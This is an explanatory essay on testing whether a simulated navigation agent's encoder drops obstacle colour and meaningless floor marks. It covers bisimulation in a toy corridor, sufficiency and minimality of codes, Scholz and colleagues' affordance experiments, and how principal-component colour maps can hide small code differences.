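# Testing whether a navigation agent's visual encoder keeps only the obstacle features that affect its behaviour

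## The question, and what counts as relevant to behaviour

A navigation agent is a robot or simulated vehicle that has to reach a place without running into things. If it steers by sight, it usually has a neural network whose encoder turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the code. The agent uses this code to choose its movements. An image contains much that steering doesn't require, such as the paint on a wall, the pattern of a carpet or the weather. Researchers would like the code to keep what matters for moving and drop the rest, because an agent whose steering depends on paint may fail if the wall changes colour. Checking whether an encoder does this takes care, partly because "what matters" has several meanings.

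Suppose a flat area has three discs on it. The black and grey discs are obstacles that stop a vehicle in exactly the same way. The green disc is a mark on the ground, and a vehicle crosses it as it would bare floor. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (Scholz, Otte and colleagues, 2022) places a simulated vehicle in an arena of this kind. An ideal encoder would presumably record the direction and distance of the nearest edge that blocks the way, and nothing about colour. A vehicle just to the left of the black disc would get the same code as one just to the left of the grey disc, and a vehicle on the green disc would get the code for open floor.

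Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, write the encoder as a function φ that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns a code z, which other papers call a representation, a latent state or an embedding. A policy is the rule that picks an action from the code. A reward is a number that the environment returns after each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A world model is a network that predicts what will follow from an action, so that the agent can test a route in prediction before taking it. Agents differ in which of these they have. The vehicle of Scholz and colleagues has a world model and a target position but no reward function, which changes what can count as relevant to its behaviour.

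The idea that seeing is largely a matter of what one can do is older than these networks. In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting, whatever its colour or texture. A wall or a cliff face is a barrier to walking. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, so an affordance depends on the animal as well as on the surface. Gibson recognised that colour matters for some purposes, since a fruit's colour shows whether it is ripe, and ripe fruit has more food value. No list of irrelevant features will therefore hold for every agent and purpose.

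Scholz and colleagues use "affordance" more broadly than Gibson, to mean anything in the surroundings that locally changes the effects of the agent's actions. In Gibson's account, some actions are possible only in some places. Scholz and colleagues' vehicle can push in any direction anywhere, but a push has less effect against an obstacle.

### Three meanings of "relevant"

On that wider definition, a feature is relevant if it changes the outcome of an action. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, use nearly the same idea to compare two states of a maze that differ only in wall colour. The same actions are available in both and lead to the same places, so the two states should share a code. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, define relevance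 by reward instead. For them, a feature is relevant if it influences the current reward or something that will influence a later one. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, define relevance by choice, and call a feature irrelevant if an agent can act optimally without knowing it.

A feature can be relevant to the outcomes of actions, to the reward or to the best action, and a short corridor shows how these differ. The corridor has three cells in a row, with the goal in cell 1 at the left end and an obstacle just past cell 3 at the right end. The obstacle is black on some days and grey on others. The vehicle can push left or right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and nothing happens after that. Pushing right in cell 3 hits the obstacle and leaves the vehicle where it was. Suppose that hitting the grey obstacle gives a reward of −1, perhaps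 because its rough surface scratches the vehicle, while hitting the black one gives 0. The colour then affects the reward, but not where any push takes the vehicle or which action is best, since left is best in cell 3 either way. An encoder that drops the colour therefore keeps everything relevant to outcomes and best actions but loses information relevant to reward.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, built a grid world in which one action only raises a colour number, and the penalty for taking it grows with that number. Colour therefore affects the action's value, though no sensible route includes the action. Their procedure kept colour and both map coordinates when it had to preserve the value of every action under optimal play. It dropped colour when it had to preserve only the best action and its value. When it had to preserve only the best action,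 it also dropped one of the coordinates, and planning with the remaining coordinate produced a worse policy.

A code can preserve the best action in every state and still prevent an agent from learning the optimal policy. Jong and Stone give a four-state example in which the agent first picks one of two actions. One gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 1; the other gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with a value of 3. The same action is optimal in both later states, so grouping states by best action merges them. A learner that uses the merged state cannot tell the two destinations apart, so it takes the immediate reward, even though the merged code can express the optimal policy.

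The meaning chosen for "relevant" also affects what training puts into a code. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, made small artificial images with a changing background and a patch in one corner that encodes a single bit. The bit is redrawn at random at every step and the agent cannot influence it, but an action earns a reward of 1 only if it matches the bit, so the best action depends on it. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six different objectives, then fitted a linear probe, a small separate model, to predict the bit from each finished code. After four kinds of predictive training without reward, the probe was right 51 or 52 per cent of the time in the main environment, where guessing gives 50. Adding reward labels to the training raised its accuracy to 100 per cent, and labelling only 2 per cent of the steps raised it to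 77 per cent. Because the images are deliberately simple, the study shows that this loss can happen but not how often it does.

Bastankhah and colleagues point out that training on one task's reward may produce a code that discards features another task needs. For example, a vehicle trained only to avoid obstacles may not encode their colour, which it would need if it later had to stop at a grey one.

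### Bisimulation in a corridor of three cells

The reward-based meaning has an exact form, which computer scientists call bisimulation. It is a way of sorting states into groups. Two states may share a group only if, under every action, they give the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, a grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy

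R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for every action a, and

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every action a and every group G.

Here R is the reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to some state in group G. The second line compares groups of next states because a grey obstacle is still grey one step later. Comparing exact next states would therefore always separate a state with a black obstacle from one with a grey obstacle, even if the two differed only in that colour.

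The corridor has six states, three positions with two colours each: 1B, 1G, 2B, 2G, 3B and 3G. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a procedure for finding the coarsest grouping, the one with the fewest groups, and prove that there is exactly one. The procedure starts by grouping states with equal rewards. It then splits any group in which the same action takes different members to different groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

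The first case omits the penalty, and only a left push from cell 2 earns a reward. The starting groups are therefore {2B, 2G} and {1B, 1G, 3B, 3G}. The larger group must be split, because a left push moves a vehicle from cell 3 into the other group but leaves a vehicle in cell 1 where it is. The resulting groups, {1B, 1G}, {2B, 2G} and {3B, 3G}, need no further splitting. This reduces the six states to three, one for each position, with black and grey grouped together in each.

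With the penalty restored, pushing right in 3G gives a reward of −1, so 3G starts in its own group. 3B separates from the goal cell as before. Cell 2 then splits too, because moving right from 2B leads to 3B and moving right from 2G leads to 3G, which are now in different groups. The result is {1B, 1G}, {2B}, {2G}, {3B} and {3G}. Each action in cell 2 gives the same reward for both colours, but the rewards differ one step later. In a longer corridor, the split would spread back cell by cell until colour mattered everywhere except at the goal.

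Other criteria group the same six states differently. The table gives the smallest possible number of groups under each criterion, assuming a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay.

| What the members of a group must share | Groups without the penalty | Groups with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| How each action moves the vehicle, now and later | 3 | 3 |
| Reward and next group under every action (bisimulation) | 3 | 5 |
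| The value of every action, given optimal play afterwards | 3 | 4 |
| The best action and its value | 3 | 3 |
| The best action alone | 1 | 1 |

The number of groups falls from five to four because of cell 2. A push to the right there is worth 0.81 for either colour, since a vehicle that acts optimally turns round in cell 3 and never touches the obstacle. A code that has to preserve only the values may therefore merge 2B with 2G, which a bisimulation must keep separate. This fits a general result in Ni and colleagues that a code that predicts the reward and the code at the next step always preserves the optimal action values, but the reverse need not hold.

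The definition has to change for an agent without reward. If R is zero everywhere, a single group of all the states meets both conditions, and the "ideal" code is a constant. Dean and Givan allow any starting partition, so one can start by grouping states by something else the agent has to predict, such as how far each action moves it. The first row of the table shows this case, where the penalty for grey makes no difference. Requiring states in a group to match exactly is also too strict for real images, since hardly any two states do, and Zhang and colleagues replace the grouping with a distance between states.

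### Sufficient codes and minimal codes

A grouping that merges nothing satisfies the definition in any environment. If every state has its own group, two states in the same group are the same state, so both equations hold trivially. In the corridor, this gives six groups and keeps the colour fully intact, with or without the penalty. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that their training method pushes the encoder toward predicting rewards and its own next code. But they note that neither of their main theorems implies the loss of distractors, because an encoder that preserved the entire history would do just as well. The pressure to discard distractors comes instead from the code's fixed, limited capacity, and they check by experiment whether the distractors have gone.

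*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines sufficient and minimal codes using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let x be the image, z the code and y whatever the task requires. The code is sufficient if I(z; y) = I(x; y), meaning that it has lost no information the task needs. It is minimal if I(x; z) is the smallest among all sufficient codes, meaning that it keeps no more information about the image than sufficiency requires. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) adds the requirement that the code be invariant to nuisances, which alter the image but are irrelevant to the task. The code is invariant to a nuisance n if I(z; n) = 0, meaning that it carries no information about n.

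In the corridor without the penalty, with all six states equally frequent, a code for position alone carries log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. Adding colour takes one more bit, for a total of log₂ 6 (about 2.58) bits. Both codes are sufficient, and a vehicle can drive identically with either.

A high success rate is, at best, evidence that a code is sufficient for the situations in the test, not that the encoder discarded anything. In the extreme case, there is no encoding at all. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) lists the unaltered image as a trivial example of a sufficient statistic, and *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on neural representations, warns of a "copycat" network that passes its inputs through and performs as well as one that extracts the useful part. Pendharkar's experiment contains a milder case, in which an encoder trained to redraw the whole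 image kept the decisive bit perfectly but also kept the irrelevant features.

Measuring minimality directly would be very useful, because a code that is both sufficient and minimal is invariant to every nuisance. But it is hard to estimate how much information a code carries about a camera image, so tests more often isolate a nuisance the experimenter already knows about, such as the colour of the discs. A good result then shows only that the encoder ignores that particular nuisance.

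### Four questions for a test

Since a score cannot settle the matter, a researcher who wants to know about the colour of the obstacles has four things to find out:

1. Is the colour in the code? A probe that reads it out reliably shows that it is.
2. Does the agent use it? To find out, one can alter the colour information inside the code and see whether the policy or the world model responds.
3. Does behaviour change with it? Here one repaints the obstacle, leaves everything else as it was, and compares routes, collisions and arrivals.
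4. Do the answers hold for looks that never occurred in training?

The code can contain an obstacle's colour even if the later layers give it no weight, so a successful probe does not show that the agent uses the colour. The agent can also use the colour without changing its behaviour. In the corridor with the penalty, a well-trained vehicle values a push to the right in cell 3 at 0.81 when the obstacle is black and at −0.19 when it is grey, but it turns left in both cases, so its routes would not reveal that it uses the colour. A failed linear probe does not prove that the colour is absent, because the code may hold it in a nonlinear form. Pendharkar added a separate estimate of mutual information partly for that reason. If the code does lack the colour and the policy has no other input, the agent can neither use the colour nor act on it.

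That reasoning applies only to colours that the code does not distinguish. An encoder trained only on black and grey obstacles may have learned to treat dark discs as blocked ground, and it could encode a bright orange obstacle as open floor. The guarantee that Freed and colleagues prove has the same limit, since it assumes that the training data cover all histories and actions.

A policy that depends on an irrelevant feature works while the feature keeps its usual relation to the obstacles, but can fail when that relation changes. Irrelevant detail can also do harm during training. Freed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Dreamer, an agent whose world model learns by reconstructing images, does well on clean benchmarks but struggles when distractors are present. They compare such training to a self-driving car that pays as much attention to the leaves on nearby trees as to the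 traffic lights. According to *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026), distractors degrade an agent both by interfering with the learning of the code and by making optimisation harder. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the code contains the distractor.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) proposes to divide the code into a part that the agent's actions influence and a part that they do not, and to steer using only the first part. The method assumes that visual distractors are uncontrollable, which is true of clouds and carpets. But a traffic light, which a driver must respond to but cannot change, would also be in the uncontrollable part, and the controllability-based encoder in Pendharkar's experiment lost a feature of this kind.

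## A simulated vehicle among obstacles that look different but block alike

The arena with black, grey and green discs comes from the third of five experiments that Scholz and colleagues ran with a simulated vehicle. Because they built the arena, they knew which visible things block the vehicle and which have no effect on it, and therefore what an ideal code would leave out. The encoder learns only from errors in predicting how far the vehicle will move in the next time step, with no reward and no image to reconstruct. The experiment tests whether that is enough to make the encoder drop colour.

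### From a position to a predicted movement

The arena is a flat area of 3 by 2 units with a border all round. The vehicle is a disc with a radius of 0.06 units. It has four diagonally mounted throttles, and each action sets every throttle to a number between 0 and 1. Because the vehicle has mass, it keeps drifting after a push. Its top speed is about 0.23 units per step, so crossing the arena from left to right takes at least 13 steps.

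At each step the network goes from the vehicle's position to a prediction in four stages:

1. The simulator supplies the position.
2. A ready-made map of the arena returns a small picture of the surroundings at that position. The picture has 11 by 11 pixels and covers a square of 0.5 by 0.5 units, centred on the vehicle. Even at top speed the vehicle's next position lies inside the square.
3. The encoder, which Scholz and colleagues call the vision model, turns the picture into the code. They tried codes of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 numbers.
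4. A transition model takes the code, the last change of position and the action, and predicts the next change of position.

The transition model receives neither the picture nor the position, so the code is its only source of information about the surroundings. With a code of size 0, it has no information about obstacles.

The encoder is tiny by current standards. Its first layer is a convolutional layer, which slides small windows of weights over the picture and records how strongly each window responds at each place. A pooling layer then keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood. A second convolutional layer follows, then a fully connected layer that leads to the code. Every layer with weights uses the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1.

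Scholz and colleagues sent the vehicle random actions, chosen so that it covered the whole arena. They recorded 200 sequences of 300 steps, using 160 (48,000 steps) for training and 40 for validation. They trained the encoder and the transition model together for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. For each setting, they trained 25 networks, each from different random starting weights. Each trained network then steered the vehicle four times, once from each corner towards the opposite one, for 200 steps a run, giving 100 runs per setting.

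### Why prediction error favours blockage

The transition model's output is a normal distribution for each of the two coordinates, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the vehicle actually moves by d along one coordinate, the training loss for that coordinate is

½ ln(2πσ²) + (d − μ)² / (2σ²).

The second term raises the loss when the mean is wrong, and raises it more when σ is small. The first term increases with σ, so the network can't minimise the loss by always predicting a large σ.

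Recording an obstacle helps the network predict the vehicle's movement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the vehicle is heading right, and it moves 0.2 units in half of the steps but an obstacle stops it completely in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both cases. Without information about the obstacle, the network does best by predicting 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If its code contains that information, it can predict either 0.2 or 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which lowers its average loss by ln 10, or about 2.3. Adding the obstacle's colour to the code doesn't lower the loss further, because black and grey obstacles stop the vehicle in the same way.

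During training, the error passes backwards from the transition model into the encoder and adjusts both. This pushes the encoder to record where the way is blocked and how far off the blockage is, but does not push it to record colour.

Training an encoder to reconstruct its input can make it keep details that don't affect behaviour. Scholz and colleagues decline to call the codes in Ha and Schmidhuber's earlier world model affordance codes for this reason, because its vision part learned by reconstructing images. *Segment to Focus* (2026) shows the same problem in LAPO, a model that learns a code for what happens between video frames by predicting the next frame. When scenes had a distracting video in the background, LAPO's predictions reproduced the video, the camera shake and the agent's randomised colours with pixel accuracy. The loss counted every pixel, so the code had to carry distractor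 information. In Scholz and colleagues' vehicle, the only training target is a change of position, which a mark on the floor never affects.

Still, the loss doesn't require the encoder to discard anything, since a code that also contains the colour can predict equally well. Scholz and colleagues describe no penalty on the amount of information in the code, and no term that pulls the codes of equivalent obstacles together. The code's small size may put some pressure on the encoder to discard colour. In their experiments the validation loss kept falling as the code grew towards 8 numbers, which suggests that extra capacity still helped, and that a network using some of it for colour would have had less for direction and distance. But a code of 8 continuous numbers could easily hold one more bit, so its size can't guarantee that the encoder discards colour.

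### How the vehicle chooses a route

Scholz and colleagues base their planner on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions it expects to lead to desired observations with little uncertainty. The planner scores each candidate sequence of actions by its expected free energy, which combines how far the predicted positions are from the target with how uncertain the predictions are. It averages both over 20 predicted steps, and a weight, β, sets how much the uncertainty counts.

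To score an action sequence, the planner predicts the first movement, looks up the picture at the predicted position, encodes it, predicts the next movement from there, and so on. The planner therefore uses the code at every imagined step. An evolutionary search samples 50 sequences at a time, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. After several rounds, the vehicle carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

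In this scheme, an obstacle's colour could alter a route if the network predicted a different movement beside a grey disc than beside a black one, or the same movement with a different uncertainty. If neither the predicted movement nor its uncertainty depends on colour, the planner treats the discs alike, whatever else the code contains.

### The baseline with one kind of obstacle

In Experiment I, the picture has a single channel, a grid with 1 wherever there is an obstacle or border and 0 elsewhere. Scholz and colleagues trained and tested the vehicle in the same arena. Larger codes lowered the validation loss and, with the evolutionary planner, also reduced the prediction error during driving and the average distance to the target. In an example with a code of size 0, the vehicle flew against one obstacle and planned a path straight through another. With a code of 8 numbers, it planned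 a path around the obstacles.

A planner that improves the actions by following gradients did worse than the evolutionary search once the network had a code. Its average distance to the target grew with larger codes, even though the prediction error fell. The gradients cannot pass through the map look-up, so they do not reflect how a change of route would change what blocks the vehicle. The later experiments use only the evolutionary search.

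To inspect the code, Scholz and colleagues drew an affordance map, which colours each location by the encoder's code for it. For a network with an 8-number code, open floor was olive green, places where the vehicle could not go right were orange, and places where it could not go left were light green. The left side of an obstacle and the arena's right-hand border had similar colours, as they should, since both stop a vehicle moving right. The colours also changed gradually with distance from an obstacle.

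Experiment II tested the trained networks, without further training, in two new arenas, one with 2 obstacles and one with 12. Performance was slightly worse with 2 obstacles and slightly better with 12. Scholz and colleagues think this is because the 2 obstacles block the direct path much more severely. Larger codes helped in the new arenas too. So the networks had learned something about obstacles in general, and had not just memorised one layout. However, all the obstacles still looked the same.

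### Black, grey and green discs

Experiment III changes the look and keeps the blockage. The picture now has three channels. The first contains the borders and the obstacles in the upper part of the arena, which Scholz and colleagues draw in black. The second contains the lower obstacles, drawn in grey. The third contains the meaningless marks, drawn in green. Each pixel of the picture then has one of these values:

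| What is at the pixel | Black channel | Grey channel | Green channel | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border or upper obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Blocks the way |
| Lower obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 | Blocks the way |
| Meaningless mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Bare floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Giving equivalent obstacles the same code is slightly harder here than it appears from the coloured discs, because the borders are in the black channel. The encoder has to match across channels to give the top of the arena the same code as the underside of a lower obstacle. In Experiment I, both were already in the same channel.

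Scholz and colleagues found no significant difference between this "hard" condition and the "easy" condition of Experiment I. Prediction error and distance to the target during driving were similar in both. The affordance map also looked much like the earlier one, with no significant visible difference between the two kinds of obstacle and no trace of the marks.

Maps in an appendix show that, as training progressed, the codes for upper and lower obstacles became more similar, the marks faded, and the codes for different movement possibilities became more distinct. This is perhaps the most informative part of the experiment, because it shows that the encoder could register the difference between the channels. The difference was present in the early maps and shrank while the network learned to predict movement.

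The similar driving performance is much weaker evidence, since a network can encode colour and still drive equally well. Scholz and colleagues also don't say which statistical test, if any, they used to judge whether differences were "significant", so it's hard to know how large a difference they could have missed. They compared separately trained networks, and did not test whether turning a black disc grey changed the route chosen by a single trained network.

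The evidence that the code no longer contains the disc's colour therefore rests on the maps. These reduce the code's 8 numbers to three colour values, so they can miss differences that those three values don't capture. They also never show the same place with the disc in both colours, because black discs occur only in the upper part of the arena and grey ones only in the lower part. A more direct check would encode the same picture twice, once with the disc in the black channel and once with it in the grey channel, and measure the distance between the two codes. This would need no new training, but Scholz and colleagues don't report it.

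An encoder that merged everything would also produce matching codes for black and grey. Two other experiments make such merging unlikely, at least for the architecture in general. In Experiment IV, the discs are patches of fog. Fog doesn't slow the vehicle, but it adds random noise to the position the simulator reports, which raises the standard deviation of the apparent movement to about 1.4 units, six times the vehicle's top speed. The map shows fog, borders and open floor in different colours. With β set to 10, nearly all runs reach the target without touching fog.

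Experiment V has four channels, for obstacles, fog, and force fields that pull the vehicle up or down. Each affects movement differently, and after 500 epochs the network gave them distinct codes. So the same kind of encoder separates channels that have different effects. However, Scholz and colleagues concluded that the codes were not disentangled, meaning the network had not learned separate parts it could freely combine. The vehicle performed worse when force fields overlapped with other features than when nothing overlapped.

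The training target is the observed change of position, so the encoder should keep anything that disturbs the observation, even if it has no effect on where the vehicle can go. Fog is one example, and an encoder that left it out because it doesn't block the way would have failed at its task.

### What 36 weights per channel allow

Scholz and colleagues give a formula for the number of parameters in the encoder. For a code of 8 numbers it comes to

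964 + 36 × (number of input channels) + 17 × 8.

This gives 1,136 parameters with one channel and 1,208 with three. Each extra channel adds 36 weights, all in the first layer, which has four filters with a 3 by 3 window of weights per channel. The rest of the encoder and the transition model are the same size in both conditions. Any difference in how the encoder treats black, grey and green has to begin with these first-layer weights.

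At each place in the picture, filter k computes

tanh( bₖ + Σⱼ ( uₖⱼ · blackⱼ + vₖⱼ · greyⱼ + wₖⱼ · greenⱼ ) ).

Here j runs over the nine pixels in the window, and blackⱼ, greyⱼ and greenⱼ are pixel j's values in the three channels. u, v and w are the filter's weights on the black, grey and green channels, and bₖ is a learned constant.

If uₖⱼ = vₖⱼ for every filter and pixel, switching a disc from black to grey does not affect the output. If every wₖⱼ is zero, the marks have no effect. Under both conditions, the filter depends only on blackⱼ + greyⱼ, which is the single channel of Experiment I. We can therefore convert any network from Experiment I into one for Experiment III that makes the same predictions, by copying its 36 first-layer weights into both the black and grey channels and setting the green channel's weights to zero. This ideal solution needs only 72 additional weights, all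 of them copies or zeros.

Training may not find that solution. The filters may respond to a green mark while later layers cancel the response, for example by subtracting one filter's output from another's. Cancellation can also happen inside a filter. If its nine green weights add up to zero, it gives no response in the middle of a large mark, where all nine pixels are 1, but it can still respond at the edge. A filter might also respond differently to black and grey, and the next layer might remove the difference. Scholz and colleagues do not report the trained weights, so the weights may have vanished or their effects may cancel out.

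In either case, prediction errors drive the weight changes. Suppose that early in training a green mark shifts the code a little towards the code for a blocked path. The transition model then predicts too short a movement near the mark, the vehicle moves further than predicted, and training on this error adjusts the weights to reduce the shift. Training could instead leave the shift in the code and make the transition model insensitive to it. But the transition model feeds the code into 32 tanh units together with the vehicle's last movement and its action, and the cancellation would have to work for every combination of these. Removing the mark in the encoder looks easier. However, the error shrinks along with the shift, so a faint trace of the mark could survive 50 epochs.

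### Merging without a penalty

Work on other neural networks gives some reason to expect this kind of merging and some reason to doubt that it is complete. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained small networks on four clusters of inputs, two with one label and two with another. Two clusters with the same label correspond to the black and grey discs, since they look different but call for the same output. The paper then tested whether a linear classifier could recover distinctions that the task did not need. The classifier did this accurately in all the networks, but its accuracy fell over training in networks with tanh units and rose in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

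They trace this to how a unit's weights change. With the output weights held fixed, the change in a unit's input weights **w** is

Δ**w** = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(**w** · **x**ᵢ) **x**ᵢ,

where **x**ᵢ is an input, εᵢ is the error on it multiplied by the unit's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the unit's function. A tanh unit that already responds strongly to black discs is on the flat part of its curve, so f′ is close to zero there and black discs add little to the update. Grey discs, to which it responds weakly, add more, and the two responses even out. In a ReLU unit the slope is 1 for any input that activates it and 0 for the rest. A unit that starts out responding only to black gets updates only from black, and the difference persists.

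Scholz and colleagues used tanh throughout, which on this account favours merging. Alleman and colleagues also found the effect in convolutional networks trained on ten classes of photographs with five labels, so that pairs of different-looking classes shared a label. However, their networks classified inputs, whereas the vehicle's network predicts distances. They also found that tanh networks kept more of the input's structure when the training inputs were very noisy.

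Whether a network discards irrelevant features can also depend on the size of its starting weights. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes networks that had to judge an image of a tree by its leafiness in one context and by its branchiness in the other. Depending on the size of the starting weights, a network either compressed the irrelevant feature in each context or kept both features in both contexts. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) similarly reports that networks with small starting weights ignore irrelevant inputs, while the others project every input into the hidden layer at random. Scholz and colleagues drew 25 sets of random starting weights per setting, but they do not report varying the size of the weights. The disappearance of the marks could therefore depend on their choice of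 weight size, which has nothing to do with affordances.

### Clean channels, familiar obstacles and a ready-made map

In Experiment III, obstacles "look different" when they occupy different channels. Each channel is 1 where its kind of object is present and 0 elsewhere, with no shadow, texture or change of light. The encoder therefore receives a picture in which obstacles, marks and floor are already separated.

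A colour photograph is harder, even with flat colours. Suppose the floor is white and the obstacles are black and grey discs, with red, green and blue values of (1, 1, 1) for white, (0, 0, 0) for black and (½, ½, ½) for grey. Any weighted sum of the three values puts grey halfway between black and white. Weights that give black and grey the same result therefore give white that result too, which makes the obstacles indistinguishable from the floor. No choice of first-layer weights can solve this as equal weights solve Experiment III. A network could still do it with the curved part of a tanh function or with later layers, but it would have to learn a threshold, and real textures would make that harder.

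The network cannot ignore a colour channel in a photograph without losing information about the shapes of things. In the vehicle's picture, however, zeroing the 36 green weights removes only the marks.

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) applies the logic of Experiment III to rendered images. It separates the physical state s and the action a from a factor c that affects only how the scene looks. The image is R(s, c), where R is the renderer, and the next state is F(s, a), which doesn't depend on c. The same set of recorded movements can therefore be rendered in one look or in several, so a difference between the trained networks can't come from the movements. Each movement appears in only one look during training, so the encoder has to learn that the looks are equivalent without seeing the same movement in two of them, much as the vehicle's encoder has to learn this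 about black and grey from separate discs.

Experiment III also does not test obstacles whose appearance is new to the vehicle, because both kinds of obstacle were present in training. The encoder learned what grey discs do from runs in which the vehicle met them. If a fourth input channel had stayed empty throughout training, its first-layer weights would have kept their random starting values, because the update to each weight is proportional to its input. An obstacle that first appeared in that channel during a test would therefore get an arbitrary code.

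The vehicle also gets a map of the arena and its exact position, except for noise in fog. The map supplies a view from above of any place the planner considers, even if the vehicle has never been there. Obstacles never hide one another, and each appears the same size and shape wherever the vehicle is. A robot with a camera would have to recognise an obstacle from different angles and distances and remember the ones it had passed. Scholz and colleagues list the constant need for look-ups as a limitation, since the vehicle can't memorise which affordances are where. For the question about colour, the map helps by removing most other reasons an encoder might fail, so a failure to merge black and grey would have been easy to interpret. But success in such favourable conditions is weaker evidence about how an encoder would handle camera images.

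### The 2024 follow-up

Scholz's publication list on the University of Tübingen's *Cognitive Modeling* pages contains one later paper on the vehicle, *Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning* (Scholz, Ayari and colleagues, 2024). It mainly studies how the vehicle should explore to learn faster, and does not repeat the test with equivalent obstacles or meaningless marks. In one of its experiments, however, the encoder kept information that has no effect on the vehicle's next movement.

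Scholz, Ayari and colleagues replaced the picture with distance sensors in eight directions, because the pixels were too coarse to show exactly where the borders were. The code now had five numbers. In one condition, the sensors' range was just long enough to register anything that could affect the next step. In the other, the range was unlimited, so the readings also included distances to far-off borders. Those distances don't affect what a push will do, but together they reveal the vehicle's position in the arena. The researchers trained five networks in each condition in one arena and measured the loss in another, where the obstacles and terrains had the same effects but were in different places.

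The networks with limited sensors made significantly better predictions in the new arena. Those with unlimited sensors had learned the training arena "by heart", in the paper's words, and predicted obstacles at the old positions. Their affordance maps were distorted, while the maps from the limited sensors showed obstacle edges and borders that block the same direction in matching colours.

The training objective, as in 2022, was only to predict movement. This objective evidently doesn't remove every feature that doesn't affect movement. In a single fixed arena, the distance to a far wall predicts where the obstacles are, and a network can lower its training loss by using that distance. The comparison with Experiment III isn't exact, since the encoder in 2024 had no convolutional layers and its hidden layers used ReLU units, which may keep more of the input, according to Alleman and colleagues'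 results.

The green marks in Experiment III were also in fixed places, so in principle they could have served as landmarks. But they added little information, because the picture already showed the obstacles near the vehicle. At most, a mark close to an obstacle might have helped locate the obstacle's edge more precisely than the pixels allow, since each pixel is about 0.045 units wide. A stricter test of whether prediction removes meaningless marks would make the marks useful as landmarks during training and then move them.

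## What a colour-coded affordance map can hide

Black and grey discs look alike in the affordance maps of Experiment III. The encoder could still record a difference between them that is too small to see in the maps but large enough for the rest of the network to use.

### From 8 numbers to one coloured dot

Scholz and colleagues make a map in four steps:

1. They go through every location in the arena where the vehicle could be, and look up the picture of the surroundings there.
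2. They run the encoder on each picture and collect the codes, 8 numbers per location.
3. They reduce each code from 8 numbers to 3 by principal component analysis.
4. They use the 3 numbers as the amounts of red, green and blue in a dot, and draw the dot at that location.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes these directions as perpendicular axes, ordered by how much of the variance each explains. Here each code is a point in 8-dimensional space. The method subtracts the average code from every code and computes Σ, the 8 by 8 covariance matrix. The first component is the direction **w**, of length 1, for which the variance **w**ᵀΣ**w** is largest. Each later component, up to the eighth, is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to all the earlier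 ones. The eight variances add up to the total variance of the codes.

The map keeps the first three components and drops the other five. The ranking depends only on variance, not on obstacles, movement or how the vehicle's network uses the code. Every location also counts equally, so a wide stretch of open floor has more influence on the components than the narrow strip beside a disc.

### A difference the map leaves out

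Suppose the codes vary in only four directions. The first three components have variances of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and encode where the way is blocked and how far away the blockage is. The fourth encodes the type of the nearest obstacle, with a value of +0.05 for black and −0.05 for grey. Each type is nearest at half of the locations, so the fourth component's variance is 0.05² = 0.0025.

| Component | Variance | Share of the total | Where it appears in the map |
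|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 52.6% | Red |
| Second | 0.6 | 31.5% | Green |
| Third | 0.3 | 15.8% | Blue |
| Fourth (obstacle type) | 0.0025 | 0.13% | Nowhere |

The map gives black and grey discs exactly the same colours, even though the sign of the fourth component in the full code always identifies the disc's type. Reporting how much variance the map keeps wouldn't reveal this problem, because the figure would be 99.87 per cent. In a real arena, the fourth component's share of the variance would probably be even smaller. If only a fifth of the locations had a disc nearby and the component were zero elsewhere, its variance would fall to 0.0005, but the type would be just as easy to read beside a disc.

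The rest of the network could use such a faint signal, because a later layer can amplify it. A weight of 10 in the transition model would turn ±0.05 into ±0.5, enough to change a tanh unit's output substantially.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to report two properties of a string of 32 binary inputs (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs. But according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy property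 and no visible effect of the hard one.

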